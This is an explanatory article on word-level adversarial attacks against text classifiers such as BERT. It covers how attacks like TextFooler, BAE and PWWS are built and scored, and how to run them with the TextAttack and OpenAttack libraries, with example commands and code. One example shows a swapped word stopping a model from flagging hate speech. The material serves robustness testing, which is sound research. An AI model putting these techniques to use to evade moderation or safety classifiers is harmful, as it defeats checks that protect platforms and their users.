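# Robustness benchmarks for text classifiers and the adversarial attack libraries behind them

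## What is a word-level attack on a text classifier, and how is it scored?

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of writing to one of a fixed set of categories. Companies and researchers use classifiers to sort film reviews into positive and negative, news stories into topics, and online comments into acceptable and abusive. Most are neural networks that have learned the task from labelled examples. They can be very accurate on ordinary text and still mislabel it after a tiny edit. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) gives an example from a classifier built from BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The classifier correctly labelled the film review "Skip the film and buy the philip glass soundtrack cd." as negative, but when a program changed "film" to "films", the label flipped to positive.

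A word-level attack automatically replaces, inserts or deletes whole words in a text until the classifier under attack, called the *victim model*, changes its answer. Researchers mostly run these attacks on their own models to test robustness. The more texts a model still classifies correctly after the attack, the more robust it is considered. The main software packages for running these attacks are TextAttack and OpenAttack.

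The idea of adversarial attacks came from image recognition, where adding noise too faint for a person to notice can make a network label a picture of a pig as an airliner. In text, a reader can always tell two different strings of words apart, as Morris and colleagues point out, so a text attack needs explicit rules about which edits are small enough to count.

### The definition

Write $x = w_1, \dots, w_L$ for a text of $L$ words, $y$ for its correct label and $f$ for the victim model, and suppose that $f(x) = y$. The attack searches for an altered text $x'$ such that:

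1. $f(x') \neq y$, so the model now gets it wrong;
2. $C_i(x, x')$ is true for every constraint $C_i$, for example a minimum similarity between the two texts;
3. the true label of $x'$ is still $y$.

A program can check the first two conditions but not the third, which would require a classifier that never errs. *OpenAttack* (Zeng, Qi and colleagues, 2020) still includes the third condition in its definition. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) and *Searching for an Effective Defender* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2021) leave it out and instead require a similarity score of at least some threshold, $\mathrm{Sim}(x, x') \geq \varepsilon$. The score is usually the cosine similarity between two vectors produced by a sentence-encoding network. In practice, researchers assume the third condition holds, but it can fail even when the meaning is preserved. For example, changing "why"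 to "wherefore" changes the correct label if the task is to tell modern from Early Modern English.

The first condition is the usual *goal function*, the test of whether an attack has succeeded. Some attacks succeed only if the model outputs one particular wrong label, rather than any wrong label, but this makes no difference when there are only two categories. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) divides every attack into four parts, two of which are the goal function and the constraints. The standard tools skip a text $x$ if the model already misclassifies it.

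### Words, characters and sentences

Word-level attacks differ from character-level attacks, which misspell words, and sentence-level attacks, which paraphrase the whole sentence or add a distracting one. A character-level attack might replace letters with digits, turning "embarrassingly foolish" into "embarrassing1y fo0lish". Word-level edits read more like ordinary writing. In the example that opens the TextAttack paper, a classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but labels "Spotless performance by the actor" negative with 100% confidence. *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) gives an example in which replacing one insult with "knuckleheads" stops a model from recognising a post as hate speech.

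Some attacks work at more than one level. Of the fifteen attacks in OpenAttack, seven change only words, two change only characters and three change whole sentences, while the other three can change words, characters or both at once.

*RTD-Guard* (2026) gives the usual reasons for focusing on word-level attacks, which are that spell-checkers catch most typos and that sentence rewriting seldom succeeds and often loses the meaning. The first reason is sound where someone actually runs a spell-checker. The second is becoming outdated, since the rewriting attacks the paper cites date from 2019 and 2021, and language models have become far better at paraphrase. It does have some later support, because *Robust Text Classification* (Sourati, Deshpande and colleagues, 2023) tested paraphrases from GPT-3.5 and found that they had little effect on either its own models or the ordinary ones used for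 comparison.

### What the attacker can observe

Attacks also differ in what they need from the victim model. Zeng and colleagues distinguish four levels of access.

- **Gradients.** The attacker has the model's internals and can compute how its error would respond to a small change at each position in the text. HotFlip, an early attack, picks its character and word swaps this way.
- **Scores.** The attacker submits texts and gets back the model's probability for each category. TextFooler, the attack that Jin and colleagues introduced, deletes each word in turn, notes how far the probability of the correct label falls, and starts replacing the words that mattered most.
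- **Decision only.** The attacker gets the winning category and no probabilities. The literature also calls this the "hard-label" setting, and new attacks for it are still appearing, *OASIS* (2026) among them.
- **None.** The attacker chooses edits blind. An attack called VIPER, for instance, replaces characters with visually similar ones without any information from the model.

Attacks with access to the classifier's gradients are called "white-box", and all others are "black-box". Black-box attacks in this field usually need the classifier's output scores. Six of OpenAttack's seven purely word-level attacks need them, as do TextFooler and BAE, the two attacks that *destroR* (2025) describes as the standard baselines. BAE uses a language model to propose replacements that fit the context.

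An attack's level of access to the model can decide the result. A defence called SAFER classifies many randomly altered copies of a text and combines the answers. When Li and colleagues combined them by averaging the scores, the model classified 31.8% of news stories correctly after TextFooler had attacked them. With a majority vote, it classified 78.6% correctly. Voting pushes the output scores towards 0 or 1, so an attack that relies on small changes in those scores has little to guide it. Li and colleagues thought this might make it unfair to compare voting defences with others. Their concern was justified, because much of the gain may come from hiding information the attack needs.

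### The usual models and datasets

The same few victim models appear throughout the literature. A word CNN (convolutional neural network) slides short windows along the text, three to five words wide in Jin and colleagues' version, and detects phrases that indicate the class. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) processes the words in order and updates a running summary. Unlike these two, BERT learns general patterns of language from a large body of text before it is trained on the classification task, a second stage called fine-tuning. The usual version has 12 layers and 110 million parameters. RoBERTa has the same design with a longer and better-tuned first stage, and DistilBERT is a smaller copy that keeps much of the performance with less computation.

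All of these models are much smaller than the language models of 2026, and most of the scores on them are old. Researchers still use them, though. For example, *Evasion Attacks* (2026) uses a DistilBERT classifier for its experiments on altered text.

The datasets are also well known. The average lengths below come from Jin and colleagues, except for SST-2, which draws on the same pool of review sentences as MR.

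| Dataset | Task | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|
| MR | Single sentences from film reviews: positive or negative | 20 |
| SST-2 | Single sentences from film reviews: positive or negative | about 20 |
| IMDB | Whole film reviews: positive or negative | 215 |
| Yelp | Customer reviews: one or two stars against four or five | 152 |
| AG News | Title and description of a news story: world, sports, business, or science and technology | 43 |
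| SNLI | Pairs of sentences derived from image captions: does the first entail the second, contradict it, or neither? | 8 |
| MNLI | The same question, on speech, fiction and government reports among other sources | 11 |

The figures for SNLI and MNLI seem to cover only the second sentence of each pair, the one TextFooler alters in the published examples.

### The formulas

Suppose there are $N$ test texts. The victim model classifies $c$ of them correctly, and the attack then flips $s$ of those $c$. Three scores follow:

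$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{c}{N} \qquad \text{accuracy under attack} = \frac{c - s}{N} \qquad \text{attack success rate} = \frac{s}{c}$$

Any two of them give the third, because accuracy under attack equals clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate). Two further measures describe how much work the attack needed. For one altered text, the share of words changed is

$$\rho = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} \mathbb{1}\{w_i \neq w'_i\}$$

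where $\mathbb{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The formula compares the two texts position by position, so it suits replacements and breaks down if the attack inserts or deletes words. The mean number of queries is the total number of times the attack consulted the model, divided by the number of texts attacked.

If a model classifies 900 of 1,000 texts correctly and an attack makes it misclassify 450 of those 900, clean accuracy is 90%, the attack success rate is 450/900 = 50%, and accuracy under attack is (900 − 450)/1,000 = 45%.

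The TextAttack documentation page *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?* describes a real run of the same kind. An LSTM misclassified 43 of 200 film reviews before any attack, so a character-level attack was run on only the other 157. It changed the LSTM's prediction on 128 and failed on 29. The attack's success rate is 128/157, or 81.5%, and the LSTM's accuracy under attack is 29/200, or 14.5%.

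### Divided by what?

In the invented example, the success rate for the same model and attack depends on the formula. The standard formula divides the 450 flipped texts by the 900 that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives 50%. Dividing by all 1,000 texts gives 45%, which matches the accuracy under attack only by coincidence. Counting every wrong answer after the attack, including the 100 that were wrong before it began, gives 55%.

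The choice of denominator matters most when two models differ in clean accuracy. If a second, weaker model classifies only 600 of the 1,000 texts correctly and the attack flips 270 of them, the attack's success rate is 45%, which makes the weaker model look slightly more robust than the first. Dividing by all 1,000 texts instead gives 27% for the weaker model and 45% for the first. The weaker model now looks much more robust, largely because there were fewer correctly classified texts to flip. Yet its accuracy under attack is worse, at 33% against 45%. A paper that reports a success rate therefore has to state the denominator, and should also report the clean accuracy.

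Papers do not always define success rate clearly. Jin and colleagues describe theirs as the number of wrong predictions divided by the total number of adversarial examples, which could mean several things. Their results match the standard formula, which divides the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy. On Yelp, TextFooler lowered an LSTM's accuracy from 96.0% to 2.1%, and (96.0 − 2.1)/96.0 is 97.8%, the rate they report. On SNLI, it lowered the accuracy of a model called InferSent from 84.3% to 3.5%. The formula gives the 95.8% in their table, whereas dividing by all the texts would give 80.8%.

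A reported success rate can differ slightly from the formula's result when clean accuracy and the attack are measured on different sets of texts. For BERT on AG News, Li and colleagues report 94.5% clean accuracy, 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler and a success rate of 79.6%, while the formula gives 79.8%. They measured clean accuracy on the whole test set but attacked a random sample of 1,000 texts from it.

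Zeng and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by sampling 1,000 texts that BERT already classified correctly, which makes $c$ and $N$ equal. TextFooler's success rate was 90%, so BERT's accuracy under attack on those texts was 10%. On the full test set, where BERT's clean accuracy was 90.3%, the estimated accuracy under attack is 9%. HEART's *Glossary*, part of the documentation of another robustness library, uses "robust accuracy" for accuracy on all samples and "adversarial accuracy" for accuracy on those the model first got right, though few papers follow that usage. In these terms, the invented case has a robust accuracy of 45% and an adversarial accuracy of 50%.

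The averages have the same problem. TextAttack's page reports that the attack changed an average of 15.5% of words and made an average of 32.7 queries over "the 157 successful attacks", but the same page counts only 128 successes. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (Singh, Brownlee and Elawady, 2026) averages the share of changed words over the whole test set, and defines the query number as the total for that set instead of a mean per text.

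### Reading the scores together

Each of these numbers means little on its own. Singh and colleagues built an attack that, in its best case, cut a model's accuracy from 76.8% to 5.8%, while BAE cut it to 27.6%. But their attack also changed nearly twice as many words as BAE did. Whether it is the better attack depends on how many edits still count as a small change.

Text length further complicates the comparison. When Jin and colleagues attacked BERT with TextFooler, the attack changed roughly 3 words per MR sentence and 13 per IMDB review, but because the reviews are longer, that was 16.7% of the words in MR and only 6.1% in IMDB. The attack also made more queries on IMDB, 1,134 per text compared with 166 on MR.

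Accuracy under attack also depends on both the model and the attack. Morris and colleagues trained an LSTM on 3,000 texts from SST-2 and ran five attacks from their library on it. Its accuracy fell from 77.3% on clean text to 64.6% under HotFlip, 25.5% under BAE and 2.2% under TextFooler. When an attack fails, there may still be a successful edit that its search missed. Any accuracy under attack is therefore an upper limit on the model's accuracy against the best edits that the same rules allow.

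### Attacking each model, or reusing stored texts

Everything so far assumes that the attack runs afresh on each model. Another option is to run it once, store the altered texts, and score every later model on them. The best-known example is AdvGLUE, from *Adversarial GLUE* (2021), which contains texts from fourteen attacks that crowd workers then checked. With a stored set, scoring a new model takes a single pass, every model is tested on the same texts, and people need to check the labels only once. Fresh attacks are slow. In *Better Robustness by More Coverage* (2020), Si, Zhang and colleagues found it impractical to attack all 25,000 IMDB test reviews, so they attacked only 488.

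The same paper measured how much this shortcut overstates robustness. TextFooler cut the accuracy of a BERT model fine-tuned on SST-2 to 5.7%, and the altered texts were stored. Two more BERT models, fine-tuned on the same data with only the random seed changed, scored 45.4% and 45.8% on the stored texts, but 3.5% and 3.0% when TextFooler attacked them directly. On IMDB the gap was wider, about 76% against 2%. Changing the seed had not made BERT more robust. The stored texts exploited quirks of the first training run that the later runs didn't share.

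*Transfer* is the ability of a text altered to fool one model to fool another, and it varies with the task. Jin and colleagues took IMDB reviews that TextFooler had altered to fool one of their three models and gave them to the other two, which still classified between 75% and 90% of them correctly. On SNLI, whose sentences are very short, the range was 49% to 68%. Sourati and colleagues stored only examples on which the attack had fooled all three of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT, hoping that these would also fool other models.

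Si and colleagues call the fresh method "targeted" evaluation and the stored method "static". The first name is confusing because a "targeted" attack usually means one that aims at a particular wrong label. They recommend the fresh method for judging defences, and their seed experiment is good evidence for this. Some earlier papers did not specify which method produced their scores, and Si and colleagues had to email the authors to find out.

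## How does the TextAttack library build and run an attack?

Morris and colleagues built TextAttack, a free Python package, to give researchers working code for many attacks in one place. Before 2020, researchers had to find each attack's code in a separate repository or write it themselves. Rewriting an old attack took time, and papers often left out small details that affected the results. Published scores were also hard to compare, because each team chose its own models and sample of texts. When a new attack beat an old one, the reason might have been a better method, a weaker victim model, or a bad rewrite of the old attack.

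Most attacks reuse pieces of earlier ones, so Morris and colleagues split every attack into four parts that a user can exchange separately:

- The *goal function*, besides testing for success, gives each altered text a score, so that the search can tell when it is getting closer. In an ordinary attack on a classifier, the score rises as the probability of the correct label falls.
- The *transformation* proposes altered texts, for example by replacing a word with each of its synonyms.
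- The *constraints* reject altered texts that break a rule.
- The *search method* determines which words to change, in what order, and which altered texts to build on.

The parts work in a loop. The search method selects a text, and the transformation returns every altered version it can make. The constraints discard versions that break a rule, and only the rest go to the victim model, so rejected versions use no queries. The goal function scores the model's outputs, and the search method uses those scores to select the next text. Some constraints apply before the transformation and prevent it from altering certain words.

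The transformation and the constraints define the *search space*, which is the set of all altered texts the attack could produce. The search method only determines how the attack explores that space. An *attack recipe* is a named, ready-made combination of all four parts. The 2020 version of TextAttack had sixteen recipes, half of which used the same search method. Users can also build new attacks from the existing parts. For example, to use TextFooler against a translation program, a user only needs to replace the goal function with one that requires every word of the translation to change.

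### TextFooler on one sentence

TextFooler's change from "Perfect performance by the actor" to "Spotless performance by the actor" is short enough to follow by hand. The victim model, a BERT classifier, initially assigns the sentence a 99% probability of being positive. The intermediate probabilities below are illustrative.

The attack first ranks the words by importance. It leaves stopwords alone, which are mostly very common words such as "by" and "the". TextFooler's list also includes "not", "never" and "cannot", because replacing them would often reverse the meaning. That leaves three words for the attack to delete in turn. The importance of word $i$ is the resulting fall in the probability of the correct label $y$:

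$$I_i = P(y \mid x) - P(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the text without word $i$. Suppose the model gives "performance by the actor" a 70% chance of being positive, "Perfect by the actor" 97% and "Perfect performance by the" 98%. The importance scores are then 0.29 for "Perfect", 0.02 for "performance" and 0.01 for "actor", so the attack starts with "Perfect".

Next, the attack fetches the 50 nearest neighbours of "perfect" in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Ordinary embeddings often place opposites close together too, because words like "good" and "bad" occur in the same kinds of sentence. TextFooler therefore uses *counter-fitted* embeddings, whose creators moved synonyms closer together and opposites further apart. These embeddings still contain odd neighbours. On the library's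 package page, Morris and colleagues show a related tool altering the sentence "What I cannot create, I do not understand." It sensibly replaces "understand" with "comprehend" and "fathom", but it also replaces "cannot" with "notable" and "significant", even though it accepts only neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8.

TextFooler then filters the candidates. A replacement must have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 to the original word and must be the same part of speech, except that nouns and verbs may replace each other. The altered sentence must also be similar enough to the previous version, as measured by Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE).

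Finally, the attack queries the model on every remaining candidate. "Spotless" flips the label, so the attack stops. If several candidates flip the label, TextFooler keeps the one whose sentence is most similar to the original. If none does, it keeps the one that lowers the probability of the correct label the most and moves on to "performance", without returning to the first word. The search is *greedy* because it takes the best immediate step each time. With three words and up to 50 candidates for each, it needs at most 3 + 150 = 153 queries after the first one. Trying every combination could take 51³, or more than 130,000, since each word can also stay unchanged.

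### Details that the papers get wrong or leave out

TextAttack's version would never run the sentence-similarity check on this example. The recipe compares 15-word windows around the changed word and skips the check if the text is shorter than that. MR sentences average only 20 words, so the attack can alter many of them without checking the whole sentence.

The check also compares the text with the version just before the latest swap, not with the original. If an attack changes ten words in a long review, each swap can pass the check while the text gradually drifts from the original.

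The thresholds have an odd history. TextFooler's inventors gave the minimum word similarity as 0.7, but TextAttack's developers found that the released code used 0.5, and they followed the code. They also found an error in the sentence check. Angular similarity is

$$1 - \frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two sentence vectors in radians. The original code left out the division by $\pi$, so its threshold of 0.5 allowed any angle up to half a radian. To keep the same behaviour with the correct formula, TextAttack uses a threshold of 1 − 0.5/π ≈ 0.841. In terms of cosine similarity, that is cos(0.5) ≈ 0.88. Someone who reimplemented TextFooler from the paper alone would have built a noticeably different attack.

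### How the other attacks differ

**BAE** keeps TextFooler's deletion-based word ranking and greedy search, but it finds replacements by hiding a word and having BERT predict what fits the gap, a task called masked language modelling. The recipe considers the 50 most likely whole words. These suit the context but need not be synonyms. In "the film was good", the word "bad" fits the gap about as well as "great", and it is also an adjective, so the part-of-speech check would accept it. Only the sentence-similarity check can stop such a swap. The BAE paper also describes versions that insert words, but TextAttack's recipe only replaces them.

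**BERT-Attack**, from *BERT-ATTACK* (2020), also uses BERT to propose replacements. To rank words, the original attack replaces each word in turn with BERT's mask symbol, while TextAttack's version uses the symbol for an unknown word. BERT-Attack has no part-of-speech check. To replace a word that BERT splits into fragments, it combines predictions for each fragment, so two fragments with 48 candidates each give 48² = 2,304 combinations. The many combinations probably explain much of the attack's slowness, which TextAttack's developers flagged with the warning "super slow".

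**PWWS**, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its synonyms from WordNet, a hand-made database that groups English words by meaning. Its ranking considers both how much a word matters and how much damage the best available synonym would do:

$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_j e^{S_j}} \cdot \Delta P_i$$

Here $S_i$ is how much the correct label's probability falls when an unknown-word symbol replaces word $i$, and $\Delta P_i$ is the largest fall that any synonym of word $i$ causes. An important word with no effective synonym therefore ranks low, whereas TextFooler would try it early and waste queries on it. But PWWS must test every synonym of every word before its first swap. For a text with 14 eligible words and ten synonyms for each, the ranking takes 14 + 140 = 154 queries, compared with 14 for TextFooler's. TextAttack's PWWS recipe has no similarity or grammar checks, so the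 quality of the altered texts depends on WordNet.

**The genetic attack**, which Alzantot and colleagues published in 2018, maintains a population of 60 altered texts instead of ranking words. In each of up to 20 rounds, it combines words from pairs of texts, favouring those that have lowered the correct label's probability the most, then swaps another word in each new text. Combining texts lets the attack find sets of swaps that work together, which a greedy search can miss. The candidate replacements for a word are its eight nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted embedding, and the attack uses a language model to keep the four that best fit the position. TextAttack's developers warn that this language model is very slow and suggest the `faster-alzantot` recipe, which uses a different one.

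**Particle swarm optimisation (PSO)** also works on many altered texts at once. Each text, called a particle, moves towards the best version it has found so far and the best version found by any particle. Candidate replacement words come from HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings down into basic units called sememes. A replacement must share the original word's sememes and part of speech. The attack does not limit the number of candidates or check sentence similarity. Population searches can be extremely slow on long texts. Morris and colleagues used only 100 IMDB reviews in their comparisons because attacks such as the genetic one and PSO took more than four days on 1,000.

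**A2T** is a 2021 attack designed to be fast enough to run while training a model. It is a white-box attack because it ranks all the words with a single gradient computation instead of querying the model once per word. It has the strictest constraints of the seven attacks described here. TextAttack's *A2T* recipe can take its candidates from either the counter-fitted embedding or BERT.

### The default settings

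Most of the settings in this table come from the appendix to the 2020 paper. The A2T settings and BERT-Attack's current number of candidates come from the library's 2026 documentation. No recipe may change a stopword or change the same word twice.

| Attack | Candidates per word | Most words changed | Checks on the replacement word | Sentence similarity | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 50 embedding neighbours | no limit | cosine ≥ 0.5; part of speech | USE, angular ≥ 0.841, 15-word window | greedy, ranked by deletion |
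| BAE | 50 BERT predictions | no limit | part of speech | USE, cosine ≥ 0.936, 15-word window | greedy, ranked by deletion |
| BERT-Attack | 8 BERT predictions (formerly 48) | 40% | none | USE, cosine ≥ 0.2, whole text | greedy, ranked by unknown-word symbol |
| PWWS | all WordNet synonyms | no limit | none | none | greedy, ranked by weighted saliency |
| Genetic | 8 embedding neighbours | 20% | embedding distance ≤ 0.5; language model | none | population of 60, up to 20 rounds |
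| PSO | all HowNet matches | no limit | none beyond the match itself | none | swarm, up to 20 rounds |
| A2T | 20 embedding neighbours | 10% | cosine ≥ 0.8; strict part of speech | Sentence-BERT, cosine ≥ 0.9 | greedy, ranked by gradient |

A2T can change up to four words in a short text, even if that exceeds its usual 10% limit. In a 20-word sentence, four words is 20%, the same as the genetic attack's limit.

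BAE and BERT-Attack both check the cosine similarity of Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) vectors, but BAE requires about 0.94 and BERT-Attack 0.2, which rejects very little. On long texts, the difference in strictness is even larger than the thresholds suggest, because BAE compares a 15-word window and BERT-Attack compares the whole text, and one swap changes a window much more than a whole review. On texts shorter than 15 words, BERT-Attack's check is stricter because BAE's doesn't run. BERT-Attack may also change up to 40% of the words, or eight in a 20-word sentence, while the genetic attack may change only four.

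BERT-Attack's inventors told TextAttack's developers by email that the 40% limit hardly matters, because most attacks need only a few changes, and that it mainly saves queries on very hard texts. They also used different similarity thresholds for different datasets, between 0.4 and 0.7 for IMDB and between 0 and 0.2 for MNLI, and applied them after the attack had finished. TextAttack applies 0.2 to every dataset during the search. Its developers argued that a real attacker couldn't work out the right threshold from the training data. Their argument is reasonable, but the lower threshold makes the recipe much more permissive on IMDB than the attack BERT-Attack's inventors tested.

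The similarity threshold of 0.936 in TextAttack's BAE recipe looks like a mistake. The BAE paper gives a cosine similarity threshold of 0.8, but BAE's code builds on TextFooler's, which omits a division by π, so TextAttack's developers converted 0.8 into 1 − 0.2/π ≈ 0.936. That value is correct for angular similarity, but the recipe applies it to cosine similarity, where the equivalent threshold is cos(0.2) ≈ 0.98. The recipe therefore seems looser than BAE's original code but stricter than the threshold in the paper.

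Because of these differences, TextAttack's developers advise against comparing recipes with their default settings. If BERT-Attack outperforms BAE, its looser constraints may account for the whole difference. When Morris and colleagues tightened the constraint thresholds of two synonym attacks to match human judgements, success rates fell by more than 70 percentage points.

### Running an attack from the command line

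This command attacks a BERT model that the library's developers had fine-tuned on MR:

```
textattack attack --recipe textfooler --model bert-base-uncased-mr \
    --num-examples 100 --query-budget 500 --random-seed 42
```

The `--recipe` option sets all four parts of the attack and their thresholds. `--model` specifies the model to attack and, for the library's own models, also selects the matching dataset. TextAttack included 82 such models in 2020. `--num-examples` sets how many texts to take from the dataset, including those that the model misclassifies before the attack.

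`--query-budget` limits how many times the attack can query the model for each text. Without it, the attack continues until it succeeds or has no more changes to try. TextFooler averages 166 queries per text on MR and 1,134 on IMDB, so a budget of 500 would let it finish on most MR sentences but stop many IMDB attacks early.

The `--random-seed` option makes random choices repeatable. This matters most for the genetic attack and PSO, which make random choices throughout the search. TextFooler's ranking and swaps are not random, so the seed should make little difference there. Morris and colleagues' example commands on the package page set neither a budget nor a seed, so a user who copies them has to add both.

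A user can list the four parts instead of naming a recipe. One example in the documentation combines WordNet synonyms with a simple greedy search, and allows changes to 75% of the words as long as the edit distance is at most 12. Edit distance is the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The 2020 paper puts a colon between a part and its settings, as in `embedding:min_cos_sim=0.8`, but the current version uses a caret, as in `embedding^min_cos_sim=0.8`, so commands of this kind from the paper need that change.

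### Attacking one's own model

TextAttack treats any program that takes text and returns a prediction as a model. Morris and colleagues recommended this principle to other library designers in a separate 2020 paper. For a typical neural network, the user writes a short file that loads the network as `model` and its tokenizer, which turns text into numbers the network can process, as `tokenizer`. The user then passes this file with `--model-from-file my_model.py` instead of using `--model`, and can load their own labelled texts with `--dataset-from-file`.

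For other kinds of classifier, the user writes a *model wrapper*, a small piece of Python that accepts a list of texts and returns a score for each category:

```python
from textattack import Attacker, AttackArgs
from textattack.attack_recipes import TextFoolerJin2019
from textattack.datasets import Dataset
from textattack.models.wrappers import ModelWrapper

class MyWrapper(ModelWrapper):
    def __init__(self, model):
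        self.model = model

    def __call__(self, texts):
        return self.model.predict_proba(texts)

attack = TextFoolerJin2019.build(MyWrapper(my_model))
data = Dataset([("A dull, lifeless film.", 0), ("A joy to watch.", 1)])
Attacker(attack, data, AttackArgs(num_examples=2)).attack_dataset()
```

The wrapper shown here is enough for TextFooler, BAE, BERT-Attack, PWWS, the genetic attack and PSO. HotFlip and A2T also need gradients, which the user must supply through an additional function, `get_grad`.

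The labels in the dataset must use the same numbering as the model's output. If the dataset uses 0 for negative and the model uses 0 for positive, TextAttack will treat nearly every correct answer as a mistake and skip the text. Very low accuracy before the attack is a strong sign of this mismatch.

### What the output reports

TextAttack records one of three results for each text. The attack is *successful* if it finds an altered text that meets the goal, *failed* if it runs out of options or queries first, and *skipped* if the model misclassified the original text. The library uses the counts of these results to calculate clean accuracy, accuracy under attack and success rate. It also reports the average share of words changed and the average number of queries.

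The code has a fourth category, *maximized*, which appears in the file list on uithub, a site that mirrors software repositories. It is for goals with no fixed endpoint, such as making a text as short as possible without changing the model's answer. None of the attacks described here use it.

An attack can fail because it tried every option its search allows, or because it hit the query budget while still making progress. The count of failed attacks doesn't separate these cases, so a low budget can make a model look robust. Comparing the number of queries used on each failed text with the budget gives a rough idea of how often the budget stopped the attack.

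The library can save each original and altered text side by side in a spreadsheet file. This file is worth keeping because the summary scores count every flipped label as a success, even when the edit changed the text's meaning.

### Text handling and caching

Neural networks process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Some earlier attack programs kept only the tokens and not the original text, which could cause errors in capitalization and word boundaries. Morris and colleagues describe an attack that replaced the end of "aren't" and produced "aren'too". TextAttack stores the original text with every altered version and makes its changes in the text itself, which keeps punctuation and capitals intact.

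TextAttack also stores the model's output for each text it tries and whether the text met the constraints. Searches often return to the same text. In the genetic attack, for example, two pairs of parents can easily produce the same child, and storing the outputs made that attack five times faster. PWWS also benefits because it tests every synonym while ranking the words, so the results for its first swap are already stored.

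Caching relies on the model always giving the same answer to the same text. This is true of ordinary classifiers but not of randomised defences like SAFER. With caching, the attack reuses one random answer for each text, so an altered text that succeeded by luck still counts as a success. Anyone testing such a defence should therefore check the altered texts again with fresh queries.

### The library in 2026

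The latest release, version 0.3.11, came out in August 2026, more than two years after version 0.3.10, which was out by May 2024. In April 2025, the open-source project index Ecosyste.ms showed 72 open issues and no code changes since July 2024. Development has since resumed. By October 2026, the documentation listed 24 recipes, including LEAP (a variant of PSO) and "bad characters" (which inserts invisible or lookalike characters). Neither was on the project's introductory page, *Generating adversarial examples for NLP models*, in June 2024.

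The developers still describe the library as "alpha", meaning an early stage of development, and its history of faults supports that label. According to TextAttack's *Releases* page, version 0.2.15 fixed a fault that made the BERT-based transformation try the *least* likely words first. Another fault made the library report too few queries. Later release notes, which the security service Safety CLI reproduces, show that version 0.3.0 fixed a further fault in the same transformation, which had considered only fragments of words as replacements. Scores for BAE and BERT-Attack from versions before 0.3.0 are therefore suspect.

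Version 0.3.7 fixed a problem with PWWS and changed the faster genetic recipe to match its paper. It also made the greedy search use fewer queries when constraints rule out some words. An attack can therefore seem more efficient in a newer study only because the library improved.

The most important recent change is to BERT-Attack. In July 2026 its recipe still used 48 candidates per word, as its inventors had recommended. By August the developers had cut the default to eight to keep the running time manageable. The attack now searches a much smaller space and will probably succeed less often. Because its name hasn't changed, "BERT-Attack, default settings" no longer identifies the attack, so papers also need to give the library version and the number of candidates.

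A2T may not run, because its recipe passes a setting called `truncate_words_to` that the greedy search code didn't accept, which causes a Python error. Users discussed the fault in TextAttack's *a2t bug* thread, and in April 2024 a maintainer invited them to submit a fix. The code shown in TextAttack's documentation still had the mismatch in June 2026. It is unclear whether version 0.3.11 fixes it, so it is best to try the recipe on a few texts before planning an experiment around it.

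The summary tables in the documentation are incomplete. For instance, they list sentence similarity as BAE's only constraint, but the code also checks part of speech. Printing the attack object in Python lists all its parts and settings, and including that printout with the results would let other researchers see exactly which attack produced them.

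## Do OpenAttack and other toolkits give the same results?

No, OpenAttack and TextAttack have produced different success rates for the same attacks. Both libraries' developers published results for attacks on a BERT classifier fine-tuned on SST-2. DeepWordBug, an attack that misspells words, succeeded on 81.3% of texts in TextAttack and 46% in OpenAttack. BAE succeeded on 66.6% in TextAttack and 77% in OpenAttack, so the ranking of the two attacks depends on the library.

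### How OpenAttack is built

Zeng and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University in Beijing, presented OpenAttack in 2021 as a complement to TextAttack. They thought TextAttack's four-part scheme was too rigid for attacks that rewrite whole sentences. In OpenAttack, each attack is a separate program that can work however its author likes, and the library provides the common machinery in seven modules:

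- *TextProcessor* splits a text into words, finds their dictionary forms and parses the sentence.
- *Victim* wraps the classifier and returns its predicted class, probabilities or gradients, depending on what the attack needs.
- *Attacker* contains the attacks.
- *AttackAssist* supplies replacement words and lookalike characters.
- *Metric* measures how similar an altered text is to the original, how fluent it is and how many grammatical errors it contains.
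- *AttackEval* runs an attack on a dataset and averages the scores.
- *DataManager* downloads word lists, trained classifiers and other files.

This freedom makes attacks harder to compare. A TextAttack user can take a constraint from one attack and add it to another, but in OpenAttack the available settings differ between attacks. According to OpenAttack's *Attackers API*, TextFooler has an adjustable similarity threshold and the genetic attack doesn't. Applying the same constraints to both could require editing the code.

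Six of the fifteen attacks were not in TextAttack at the time. Three of them work on whole sentences. SEA applies paraphrasing rules, SCPN rewrites the sentence in one of ten grammatical patterns, and GAN generates a new sentence with a neural network. The other three are VIPER, FD (which uses gradients to choose replacement words) and UAT (universal adversarial triggers). UAT finds a few words that push the model towards a wrong answer when added to almost any text.

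OpenAttack could also attack Chinese classifiers and process several texts in parallel. Parallel processing matters for slow attacks such as PSO, which took 102 seconds per text, or more than 28 hours for 1,000 texts. A second process cut that to under 15 hours. TextAttack has since added Chinese, French and Spanish recipes and a `--parallel` option that spreads an attack across several graphics processors. It still has no recipe that paraphrases whole sentences.

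### OpenAttack's own benchmark

Zeng and colleagues ran all fifteen attacks on a BERT model with a clean accuracy of 90.31% on the SST-2 test set. They sampled 1,000 sentences that the model classified correctly, allowed at most 500 queries for each, and otherwise kept the default settings. The table shows the nine attacks they ran at word level. LanguageTool, an automatic checker, counted the grammar errors.

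| Attack | Success rate | Words changed | Grammar errors | Queries per text | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 90% | 11% | 4.6 | 130.5 | 5.8 |
| BERT-Attack | 87% | 31% | 4.4 | 51.9 | 2.4 |
| PSO | 82% | 14% | 2.9 | 177.9 | 102.4 |
| PWWS | 78% | 20% | 2.9 | 124.8 | 5.3 |
| BAE | 77% | 68% | 4.3 | 103.0 | 3.0 |
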